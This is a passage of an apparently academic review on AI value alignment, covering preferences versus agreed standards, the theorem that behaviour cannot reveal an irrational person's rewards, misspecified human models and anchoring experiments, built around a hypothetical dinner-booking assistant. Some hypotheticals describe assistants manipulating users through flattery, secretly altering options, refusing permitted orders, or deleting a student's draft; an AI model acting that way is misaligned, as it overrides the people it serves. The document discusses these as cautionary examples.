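Knowing people's reasons also makes it easier to work through their disagreements. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite. Their rankings show only that they disagree. If they also explain that the first group cares about finding the truth and the second about people's safety, they can discuss those goals and may find a rule that serves both.

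Edelman and colleagues also use this point against attempts to repair preferences. Anyone who corrects for bias or excludes distorted choices needs a standard from outside the preferences, as Mara's case showed. Thick models need such a standard too, but they let people inspect and dispute it.

Klingefjord and colleagues have tried one such model. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Some who at first wanted ChatGPT to quote the Bible ended up talking about whether the girl could consult mentors she trusted. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample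 of Americans considered the process and result fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging evidence that people would see the process as legitimate, but it doesn't show that the resulting advice would help the girl. The interviewer may also have influenced what people said they valued. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

Researchers have so far made little use of these standards. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79% didn't define or describe values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on utility maximisation. Only 3% described values thickly, in their social setting.

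These figures support the claim that preferences dominate, with some reservations. Smart and colleagues found the papers through citations of four influential works, including well-known papers on RLHF, so the sample leans towards methods that use preferences. It also stops at 2024. Annotators agreed on whether a description was thick or thin only 52.8% of the time, compared with 84.2% for whether a paper used utility maximisation. The 3% is therefore a rough estimate. The disagreement also points to a problem for building thick models, because designers will need to recognise thick descriptions.

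Smart and colleagues want to move further away from economics than Edelman and colleagues do. They turn to anthropology, in which values get their meaning from particular cultures and situations. They criticise alignment researchers for mistaking idealised models for what people care about. Edelman and colleagues want more formal structure, so that engineers can check how a machine reasons.

### Mara's assistant under agreed standards

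A plausible set of standards for a dinner-booking assistant, built from the ideal of a good assistant, might look like this:

| Situation | The assistant may | The assistant may not |
|---|---|---|
| Mara plans her route at noon | Tell her that she usually stops for doughnuts, and offer the longer way | Secretly remove the shop from her map |
| She picks from a list at one | Order the list by a rule she can see, such as distance | Put a meal first to earn a commission |
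| She asks for doughnuts at three | Remind her once of her plan, then order them | Refuse, stall or keep nagging |

The rule for three o'clock shows how the justification works. If the assistant refused to order the doughnuts, Mara could object that her dinner is her own business and that the assistant might be wrong about her. If it said nothing, she could object at noon that a reminder would have taken only a few seconds. She has no comparable objection to one reminder. The doughnut shop could object if the assistant lied about its food, but not if the assistant accurately mentioned Mara's plan.

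Scanlon's test doesn't settle every detail. At noon Mara might want two reminders, and at three she might want none. One reminder is a reasonable compromise, but a setting she can change might be better.

The assistant can act well under these rules without deciding whether the doughnuts are a mistake. But it could follow them perfectly while Mara eats doughnuts every day and regrets it every evening. If most users ended up like this, the people who wrote the standards would have a reason to change them, so they still have to give some thought to how well users' lives are going.

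### Irrational people at the negotiating table

The people who negotiate the standards have the same biases as everyone else, so calling their judgements standards instead of preferences doesn't make them more reliable. *Against Coercion* similarly argues that the people who compare answers for RLHF usually aren't experts in ethics and can be swayed by neat formatting and a confident tone.

A contractualist can reply that bias does less damage in a negotiation. Negotiators consider a few general rules rather than thousands of separate answers. They have to give reasons to the people a rule would hurt, and they can change the rule if it works badly. This reply is plausible, but it needs evidence from real negotiations, since Levine and colleagues tested language models rather than groups of people.

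Another reply is to ask what people would agree to under better conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept hypothetical agreements, partly because real ones are slow to reach and don't cover every case. But someone then has to specify those conditions, which brings back the disputes about what a person would want on reflection.

Bad values may be a worse problem than bad reasoning. *Position* (2026) also rejects preferences as the target, but warns that a negotiation among people with harmful values may endorse those values. Suppose a town's restaurants and most of its diners want the assistant to refuse bookings from an unpopular minority. Under Scanlon's test, the minority could reject this rule because it affects them most, but the majority could reject the alternative. The test gives the right result only if the majority's objection is unreasonable, and deciding that already requires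 a moral judgement. *Position* would instead set non-negotiable requirements before any negotiation begins. These protect the minority more directly, but whoever sets them has to justify them to people who disagree.

### Reading the rules

Even a good standard needs interpretation. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot is instructed to be helpful, which could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without solving the problems. Developers can add more instructions, but they can't easily predict how the new ones will interact with the old.

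Levine and colleagues suggest reading a rule as a rough summary of what people would agree to. Read this way, an "emergency vehicles only" sign might allow an ordinary car taking a doctor to an emergency, but not an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend. Similarly, enforcing a town's ban on noise after ten would protect nobody if every neighbour were at the noisy party and had consented to it.

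This is how sensible people read rules, but it is risky in a machine that only predicts consent. If an agent opens the protected file because it expects the owner to approve, and the owner doesn't, it has broken into her files. Mara's assistant could likewise refuse to order the doughnuts because a simulated Mara agreed to the refusal. The reasoning behind resource-rational contractualism suggests that the assistant should ask Mara instead of simulating her, because asking is easy and more reliable. Predicted consent is easier to defend when the person can't be reached, little is at stake and the assistant can undo what it did.

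### Standards or preferences about conduct?

A defender of preferences can argue that this approach still relies on them. If Mara agrees that her assistant should remind her once, she prefers an assistant that reminds her once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that a utility function can cover whole sequences of events, so it could give the highest score to those in which the assistant behaves as agreed. Maximising that function would then lead to the same actions as following the standard.

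One reply is that, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, even doing nothing. The existence of such a function therefore doesn't explain why the assistant should behave in that way.

The other reply is about changing preferences. Suppose months of flattery lead Mara to prefer an assistant that flatters her. An assistant that aims at her current preferences should keep flattering her, while one that aims at a standard she could accept has to consider whether flattery produced her approval. The defender can respond by counting only preferences that nobody has manipulated, but then he needs a standard for what counts as manipulation.

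The defender has a stronger case against the formula from Levine and colleagues, which defines a good agreement by how much utility each person gains. That version of contractualism is a theory about preferences, so it has the same problem with people who lack consistent preferences. Scanlon's version avoids this problem but relies on a notion of reasonableness that nobody has defined precisely enough to program.

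For a finished machine whose behaviour is fixed, the two descriptions may differ only in words. They differ in practice while people are still building it, because they lead developers to ask different questions. Mara may pick the reply that orders the doughnuts without comment if a developer asks her at three which she likes better, but the one with the reminder if the developer asks which a good assistant would give.

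## Can behaviour reveal what an irrational person wants?

An assistant that follows agreed standards still has to learn what Mara likes, and most of its evidence is her behaviour. When her assistant concluded that she probably preferred salad, it relied on its designers' description of how she discounts the future. It would be better if a machine could learn both her preferences and her biases just by watching her for long enough.

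*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observing behaviour is never enough by itself to reveal what a person wants. The proof assumes that the machine knows Mara's surroundings perfectly and knows her whole policy π, so it can predict what she would do in any situation and has nothing left to observe. It still has to find her reward function *R* and the planner *d* that turns *R* into behaviour, and it knows only that together they produce her policy: *d*(*R*) = π.

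### Every reward function fits every behaviour

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *d* satisfies *d*(*R*) = π. The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose any reward function *R*, however absurd. Suppose, for example, that Mara wants above all to be hungry.
2. A planner is a rule that assigns a policy to each reward function. Nothing observed so far restricts which rule she follows.
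3. Let *d*<sub>π</sub> be the planner that assigns π to every reward function.
4. Then *d*<sub>π</sub>(*R*) = π, so a person who wants to be hungry and plans this way would do exactly what Mara does.

*R* could have been any reward function, so even perfect knowledge of her behaviour rules none out. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial and compare the result to the philosopher David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

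The same gap appears if the machine reasons with probabilities. To update its beliefs about *R*, it needs the probability of her behaviour given *R*, which is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_d P(\pi \mid R, d)\,P(d).$$

This has no value until somebody supplies P(*d*), the probability of each planner before any observation.

Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't fully determine a person's rewards. The zero point and unit of the rewards are arbitrary, but this is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear once the machine has watched a rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity between planner and reward is worse because it remains even after the machine has watched the person in every environment, and it affects what the machine should do.

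Three extreme explanations of Mara's behaviour show how much the reward attributed to her can vary. In the first, her reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. In the second, her reward is always 0. In the third, her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.

| Explanation | What Mara wants | How she chooses | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
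| She always succeeds | To set out for salad at noon and buy doughnuts at three, exactly as she does | She takes the most rewarding action available at that moment | Leave her routine alone |
| She acts by reflex | Nothing | She follows the same routine whatever the rewards are | Anything, including cancelling her dinner |
| She always fails | To avoid exactly what she does | She takes the least rewarding action every time | Stop her at every turn |

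Nobody would believe the last two, but all three predict her behaviour perfectly, so no further observation could count for one and against another.

In physics, two theories that make identical predictions are equally useful in practice. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about this theorem, describes a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. An engineer could build the same satellite with either theory. But an assistant that acts on the wrong explanation of Mara's behaviour may do the opposite of what she wants. A commenter on the post gives a less extreme example, in which two machines could predict people's behaviour equally well. One infers that a coffee drinker would prefer to drink less, and treats the coffee as a mistake. The other observes that people who try heroin then act as though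 they want it, and treats never having tried it as the mistake.

### How much the machine could lose

A machine that knows nothing about *R* might still look for a safe policy, one that does tolerably well whatever Mara wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that the protection is limited. Write Reg(ρ, *R*) for the regret of a machine that follows policy ρ when her reward function is *R*, meaning the value she loses compared with the best policy for *R*. Then for any ρ,

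$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\rho, R) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\rho',\,R} \text{Reg}(\rho', R).$$

Whatever the machine does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could ever lose.

This follows from comparing the reward function that has the largest worst-case loss with its exact reverse. The regrets of ρ under the two always add up to the difference in value between the best policy and the worst, so at least one of them must be half that difference or more.

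Suppose the assistant has to choose between salad and doughnuts, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. If it always orders salad, it could lose as much as 2 compared with the better choice. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is never more than 1, and no other rule gives a better guarantee.

Knowing everything about Mara's behaviour doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee, though real assistants may do better than the worst case. In the published NIPS reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer considered this part of the paper hardly new, since Everitt and colleagues had proved the same thing about corrupted rewards. The reviewer thought the real contribution was what the paper showed about simplicity.

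### Why simpler explanations don't help

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (*K*), the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Any explanation that fits must be about as complex as Mara's policy or more so. Given a planner and a reward function, a very short program can apply one to the other and output π. If *c* is the length of that short program, then

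$$K(d,R) \;\geq\; K(\pi) - c.$$

The extreme explanations, however, are barely more complex than the policy. A program that outputs π needs only a line or two more to encode "she does this whatever she wants" or "she gets 1 for doing this". These explanations are therefore close to the simplest possible.

Excluding these three would not solve the problem. Any sensible explanation of Mara, with planner *d* and reward function *R*, can be changed by reversing *R* and giving her a planner that reverses any reward function it receives before using *d*. The two reversals cancel, so the new explanation predicts exactly the same behaviour. It is about as simple as the original, but in it all her preferences are reversed.

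Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express such steps briefly. They need this condition because an explanation's complexity depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation of Mara and every alternative takes a million characters. Applying Occam's razor would then lead to the sensible explanation, but only because the designer had built that result into the language.

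The further claim, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the extreme ones, is a conjecture. They support it in three ways.

A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has to include a lot of detail about her biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strongly such numbers affect her and explain why the effect seems to be greater for chocolate than for wine.

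People's judgements about what is rational also vary in ways that behaviour doesn't determine. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers to the Allais gambles were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. To choose one sensible explanation, a program would need extra information about whose judgement to follow.

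Finally, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that turns behaviour into preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this only suggests that no such rule exists.

The proofs alone show that Occam's razor can't favour the sensible explanation by more than a small constant. If the conjecture is also true, the razor favours the absurd explanations.

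The size of the constant also matters because, under the usual way of turning complexity into probability, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's starting probability. Twenty extra bits would make it about a million times less likely. The reviewer who doubted the theorem's novelty also asked for upper limits on the constants in the submitted version. The final version instead relies on a constant that the authors "feel is intuitively low enough". That seems fair for the reversed explanation, which is not obviously longer or shorter than the unreversed one. It is less convincing for the other explanations, where a few dozen bits could matter.

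Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the reflex explanation, which runs as fast as the policy does. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the explanations in which Mara always succeeds or always fails, and limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the reflex explanation. Requiring the two to be about equally complex, as some people have suggested, allows an explanation in which Mara acts by reflex in some situations and gets exactly what she wants in others, which is no more believable.

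### How people manage to judge one another

People do infer each other's preferences from imperfect behaviour, as with the stranger pulling at a door marked "push", and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. People who agree must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, which they can't have got from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

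This makes the theorem less discouraging than it first appears. A machine doesn't have to infer preferences from behaviour alone if its designers can write down what people already take for granted. But shared assumptions can be wrong, and people agree about the door more readily than about the Allais gambles or Mara's doughnuts.

Evidence about how a person thinks could also help, because the theorem concerns only what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and loses only if he holds a particular pair of tens, but he is betting very confidently. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens, and wants to flatter him by letting him win. Both explanations fit her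 call, although they give her opposite rewards for this hand.

If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below one half.

If Alice is human, the observer would need to know which activity in her brain represents her chance of winning, and working that out requires further assumptions. Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour and the theorem applies to it. The observer would still have to assume something about when people describe their motives honestly and accurately.

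### Learning a person's biases from examples

Behaviour can reveal a lot if we assume enough about the planner. For example, if Mara follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, unlimited observation reveals how she ranks every possible policy. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker assumptions that still allow useful inferences.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They trained a neural network to turn reward functions into behaviour as a particular person does, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce her behaviour.

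To make this possible, they first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out a planner that changes arbitrarily from one task to the next, but it doesn't rule out someone who wants the opposite of what she seems to want and consistently fails to get it. They therefore also assumed either that they knew what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that her choices were close to the best possible. When they made the second of these assumptions, they trained the network to imitate a perfect planner before showing it any biased behaviour.

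The tests used 12 kinds of simulated people moving around small grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some of these people discounted hyperbolically, some planned only a short way ahead, and some were too confident or too cautious about slipping off course. Half also chose with Boltzmann noise. Shah and colleagues then had a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards, and measured how much of the maximum true reward it earned:

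| What the method assumed | Share of maximum reward, on average |
|---|---|
| The person always chooses optimally | 67.0% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| The planner is unknown, but rewards are known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| The planner is unknown but close to optimal | 86.4% |
| The planner is unknown, with no starting point | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without the starting assumption, the method predicted behaviour best but inferred almost useless rewards. It correctly predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves on new grids, compared with 64% when it started from a near-optimal planner. A developer who chose among these methods by how well they predicted behaviour would have picked the one that was worst at inferring rewards.

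The two learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average, but they rely on neural networks, which plan imperfectly. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning calculation, the score for inference from an optimal person's behaviour rose from about 87% to 98%. They conclude that approximate planning lowers the score more than learning the bias raises it. Their full results are more mixed. For a hyperbolic discounter who made no random errors, the exact calculation scored 96% even though it ignored her bias, compared with 91% for the network trained on known rewards. When she also made random errors, the exact calculation's score fell to 48%, while the network scored 98.5%.

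All of these people were simulated, and Shah and colleagues regard a fixed way of planning as a strong assumption. Someone who plans her holidays well may still be bad at meeting deadlines, so a machine that learns her biases from one part of her life might be misled in another.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Abdel Sadek and colleagues model a person who is still learning, like a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They don't try to identify the planner. One version of their model assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero.

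An observer can then find her best option with a very simple rule, which is to guess that it is whatever she chose last time. The observer's loss at each step is the loss she made one step earlier. If her total regret after *T* choices is at most *f*(*T*), and no single choice can lose more than 1, the observer loses at most

$$1 + f(T),$$

where the extra 1 covers the first guess. As her average loss disappears, so does the observer's.

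But no method can be sure of recovering the rest of her preferences. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 to her and she happens to choose them from the start. She has no regret whether comedies are worth 0.9 or 0.1, so her choices are the same in both cases. Any estimate of what comedies are worth to her is wrong by at least 0.4 in one of the two cases, however many thrillers she watches.

This would be enough for an assistant that only has to put on her usual kind of film, but not for one that has to pick a substitute when no thriller is available or judge whether a thriller is worth an extra $5.

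If she instead settles into Boltzmann choice with a known β, she keeps choosing comedies occasionally, and how often depends on how much she values them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can then estimate all of her rewards by counting her choices, if it knows the sum of those rewards. Simulations by Chan and colleagues likewise show that people who make certain kinds of mistakes reveal more about what they want than people who don't.

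### Confirmation bias and staged failures

A learner's early mistakes fade, but some biases also distort what she learns. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Observation to Intervention* whether a machine could detect such biases from a person's choices. Their simulated user repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds or fails with some fixed probability. She updates her beliefs correctly on the outcomes she perceives, but she may misperceive them. The machine sees which options she picks but not whether they succeed.

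They begin with a fixed bias that ignores her expectations. If she perceives a success as a success with probability *u*, and a failure as a success with probability *v*, then an option that really succeeds with probability μ seems to her to succeed with probability

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

Suppose Mara chooses between two cafés, one where meals are good 80% of the time and one where they are good 50% of the time. She is distracted and enjoys only half of the good meals, so the cafés seem good to her 40% and 25% of the time. Someone who perceives meals accurately, but whose cafés really are good only 40% and 25% of the time, would make every choice with the same probabilities as Mara. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on choices alone can distinguish the two people better than guessing. In their simulations, three methods of classifying users were right 50.0% of the time,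 even with 800 choices.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. She accepts evidence that agrees with her expectations and tends to dismiss evidence that doesn't. If she becomes confident in a mediocre café, she may explain away its bad meals and go there forever. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on her initial beliefs, this happens with nonzero probability. In one simulation, a biased user had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one after 1,000 choices.

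The same stubbornness lets the machine identify the bias by deliberately making the user's chosen option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user learns from the failures and switches to another option, while a biased user dismisses them and keeps choosing the same one. Biechy and colleagues prove that enough consecutive failures will distinguish the two with any desired reliability, provided that the bias is strong and the user is already confident enough.

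For one set of conditions, the theorem guaranteed success after 260 failures. In simulation, 16 failures were enough to tell the two kinds of user apart about 95% of the time, if both kinds were equally common. A gentler version, which interferes only when the user picks the option herself, took 27 rounds but imposed about 10 failures on an unbiased user instead of 16.

Staged failures don't always help identify the fixed bias. If Mara never mistakes a bad meal for a good one, she perceives each staged failure accurately, as an unbiased user would, so the two still can't be distinguished. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether passive observation could reveal confirmation bias.

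The no-free-lunch theorem still applies to interventions, because a complete policy already includes what Mara would do after 16 ruined dinners. The test works because the researchers specify in advance how a biased user and an unbiased one would each respond. It identifies whether she is biased, but not what she wants. The experiments involved no people, and Biechy and colleagues accept that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away. They say that nobody should fabricate outcomes, and that tests should use consenting people, low stakes and counter-evidence that people can check. Mara's assistant could, for example, show her what other diners thought of the café.

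### Separating what people believe from what they want

Economists have their own method for inferring preferences from a series of choices, called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both methods and find that they share most of their mathematics. Both assume that people choose rationally given their beliefs. A person values an action *a* in a situation *s* at

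$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *p* is the probability of each situation *s′* that might follow, *V* is the value of that situation, and γ is the weight given to the future.

A person's choices depend on the value she expects from each action, which combines her rewards with the probabilities she has in mind. Those probabilities may be wrong, and an observer who knows neither them nor her rewards can't work out either one from her choices alone. Suppose a student can apply for a scholarship, and applying takes effort worth 1 unit to her. She might value the scholarship at 20 units and think she has a 10% chance, or value it at 4 and think she has a 50% chance. Either way, she expects a net gain of 1 unit, so she applies. Now suppose an assistant could guarantee her the scholarship if she did more work, bringing her total effort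 to 5 units. She would gain 15 units in the first case and lose 1 in the second.

Shah and colleagues give an example with a worse outcome. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. Most people would say he underestimated the work. A machine that attributes his behaviour to hyperbolic discounting could instead infer that he enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

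One remedy is to watch people when we know what they believe. If Alice had seen Bob's cards before calling, her call would show whether she wanted to win. This still assumes that she wants the same thing whether or not she knows his cards.

Economists and AI researchers also read the Boltzmann formula differently. Suppose Mara chooses between salad and doughnuts, with both available now and β = 1. The formula predicts that she will pick doughnuts about 2% of the time. AI researchers usually treat those choices as errors. Economists who use dynamic discrete choice models assume that she never errs, and that on those days she had a reason to prefer doughnuts that the observer couldn't see. Rawat and Rust show that if these hidden reasons follow a particular statistical distribution, both readings give the same choice probabilities. An assistant that switched her to salad would leave her 4 units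 better off if she had erred, but worse off if she had a hidden reason to prefer doughnuts.

Strong assumptions can still be useful where they are roughly true. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips. It weighed traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Most travellers want to reach their destination and have some idea of how to get there, so it is safer to assume that their routes are sensible than to assume that their diets or savings are.

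### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Any assumption about how people choose that is precise enough to let us infer their preferences from their behaviour will be at least slightly false. In practice, it matters whether a small error in the model of a person causes a small or a large error in the inferred preferences.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that both can happen. They measure the difference between assumed and real behaviour by the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. They measure the error in the inferred rewards by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

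The bad result applies when people choose from a continuous range, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred rewards is more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this person by altering her behaviour only at the actions the machine happened to observe. In their example, someone with one very unusual preference is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose within a tiny interval around the observed action. That action is then strong evidence of the unusual preference, but the machine misses it. Real people are unlikely to be irrational in this particular way.

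The good result excludes these cases by requiring the probabilities of a person's choices to change smoothly as her rewards change, a condition called strong log-concavity. In rough terms, if making chocolate more rewarding has led her to choose it over vanilla, making it still more rewarding never sends her back to vanilla. Under this condition,

$$E\big[\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\; E\big[\text{KL}(\text{real behaviour} \,\|\, \text{model})\big],$$

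where θ\* holds her true reward parameters, θ̂ holds the inferred ones, and *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. With *c* = 0.5, an average divergence of 0.01 limits the expected squared error to 0.04. Halving the divergence halves the limit, so any improvement in the model helps.

For particular biases, the guarantee can be too loose to use. Hong and colleagues show that if someone is more short-sighted than the model assumes, the divergence is at most proportional to the gap between the true and assumed discount factors. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, their formula allows a divergence of up to 50, which is almost useless as a limit on the error. In simulations, the errors grew more slowly than the theory allowed.

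They also tested ten real people, who played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The machine had to infer where the pad was. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the machine's model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, but the machine had only one number to infer, and the researchers could build an accurate model of the players because they already knew where the pad was.

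In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They prove that a wrong model is certain to be harmless only if the person's real behaviour is what the model would predict for someone with equivalent preferences. A wrong β meets this condition, because someone with β = 2 who values salad at 10 and doughnuts at 6 acts exactly like someone with β = 1 who values them at 20 and 12, and both rank the meals in the same order. Mara's discounting does not meet it. At the doughnut shop, she acts like a Boltzmann chooser who values doughnuts 2.67 units more than salad, so a machine that uses the plain formula gets her ranking backwards.

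*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends this to errors of different sizes. Skalse and Abate object to measuring errors by the distance between reward parameters, as Hong and colleagues do. A reward function that puts salad 0.01 above doughnuts is very close to one that puts it 0.01 below, but the preferred dinner is different. Salad is preferred whether it is 4 or 400 above doughnuts, even though those reward functions are far apart. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance between 0 and 1 that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that, by this measure, very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred rewards.

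A small error in the assumed discount rate can compound into a large error in the inferred value of a distant benefit. Suppose someone is only just willing to give up one unit of pleasure today for a benefit in 50 years. The benefit must be worth about 4.4 units to her when it arrives if she discounts the future by 3% a year, and about 7.1 if she discounts it by 4%. Assuming 4% when her true rate is 3% would therefore overstate the benefit's value to her by 62%.

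The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because Hong and colleagues average over the situations a person meets and assume that her behaviour changes smoothly, while Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that holds for every reward function under consideration. The average is a reasonable guide for an assistant that books dinners much like the ones it has already seen, but a poor one for a machine that uses the inferred rewards somewhere new. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some new environments would magnify a small disagreement between the inferred and true rewards, and that they can't limit the damage without knowing the environment.

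They also warn that someone who relies on their guarantee when its condition fails could get a disastrous answer without noticing. The assistant can't check the condition just by watching Mara, because the condition concerns how her choices would change if she wanted different things. That is a fact about her planner, and her behaviour alone doesn't determine what her planner is.

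## Do people have settled preferences to find?

The results on inference all assume that Mara has a reward function and address whether a machine could find it. For some of her choices, she may have no settled preference to find. If her assistant asked what a salad at three o'clock is worth to her, she would name a price even if she had never thought about it. She might be reporting a value she already had or making one up because she was asked. Better data and a better model of her biases would help only if she already had a value.

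### Prices from a social security number

The best-known evidence that people make up values comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). In the experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, they first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase.

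The digits have nothing to do with the goods, but students with above-median digits stated prices 57% to 107% higher than the others. On average, students in the top fifth by digits would pay about $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lower-rated one. They knew which of two similar goods was better, but seemed unsure what either was worth to them.

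Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices. For example, she might accept any price from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine, and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, she could say yes or no. Once she has said yes, she must also be willing to pay $25 for the rare bottle, and her later prices will fit the first answer. Someone who remembered all her choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, even if her first choice was arbitrary. Consistent choices are therefore weak evidence that a person had preferences before she began choosing.

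To test whether the students just didn't know enough about the products, Ariely and colleagues played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second sound, then asked how much money they would need to hear such sounds again. People first asked whether they would do it for 10 cents wanted about 40 cents on average, while those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60. Everyone had just heard the sound, so not knowing what it was like can't explain the gap. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, goes further and reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

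Later experiments have mostly found weaker effects. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found a moderate correlation between the number people saw first and the price they gave, smaller than in the early work. Using real money made no discernible difference. Plainly random numbers had less influence than other numbers, which may be partly reasonable, since a suggested price can be a clue to what a product is worth. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that the effect is reliable in classic tasks but inconsistent when people state preferences. The $16 and $56 keyboards are therefore probably an extreme case. But even a moderate effect is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have an exact price in mind for everything.

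### Two bets that change places

An older finding casts doubt on whether people have settled rankings, as well as settled prices. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet but asked for more money to sell the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate these preference reversals, partly by using real money, but the reversals persisted.

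Suppose a student prefers the safer bet to the long shot, but the lowest price she would accept is $4 for the safer bet and $5 for the long shot. If her prices are accurate, she prefers the long shot to $4.50 and $4.50 to the safer bet, so her preferences form a circle.

But her prices may not be accurate. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman also had people choose between each bet and a sum of cash. Only about a tenth of the reversals were circular preferences. Most often, people had overpriced the long shot, and took the cash even when it was less than the price they had named. Asking people to name a price in dollars seems to draw their attention to the size of the prize.

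This supports the view that people have real preferences behind their mistakes, because most of these people's choices were consistent with each other once the researchers set the prices aside. But it doesn't explain why choices should count for more than prices, and a machine that learned only from prices would infer the opposite ranking.

### What a chatbot's raters are reporting

People who give judgements for RLHF often face questions they have never considered. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether an answer reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with other people's. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers were close to random.

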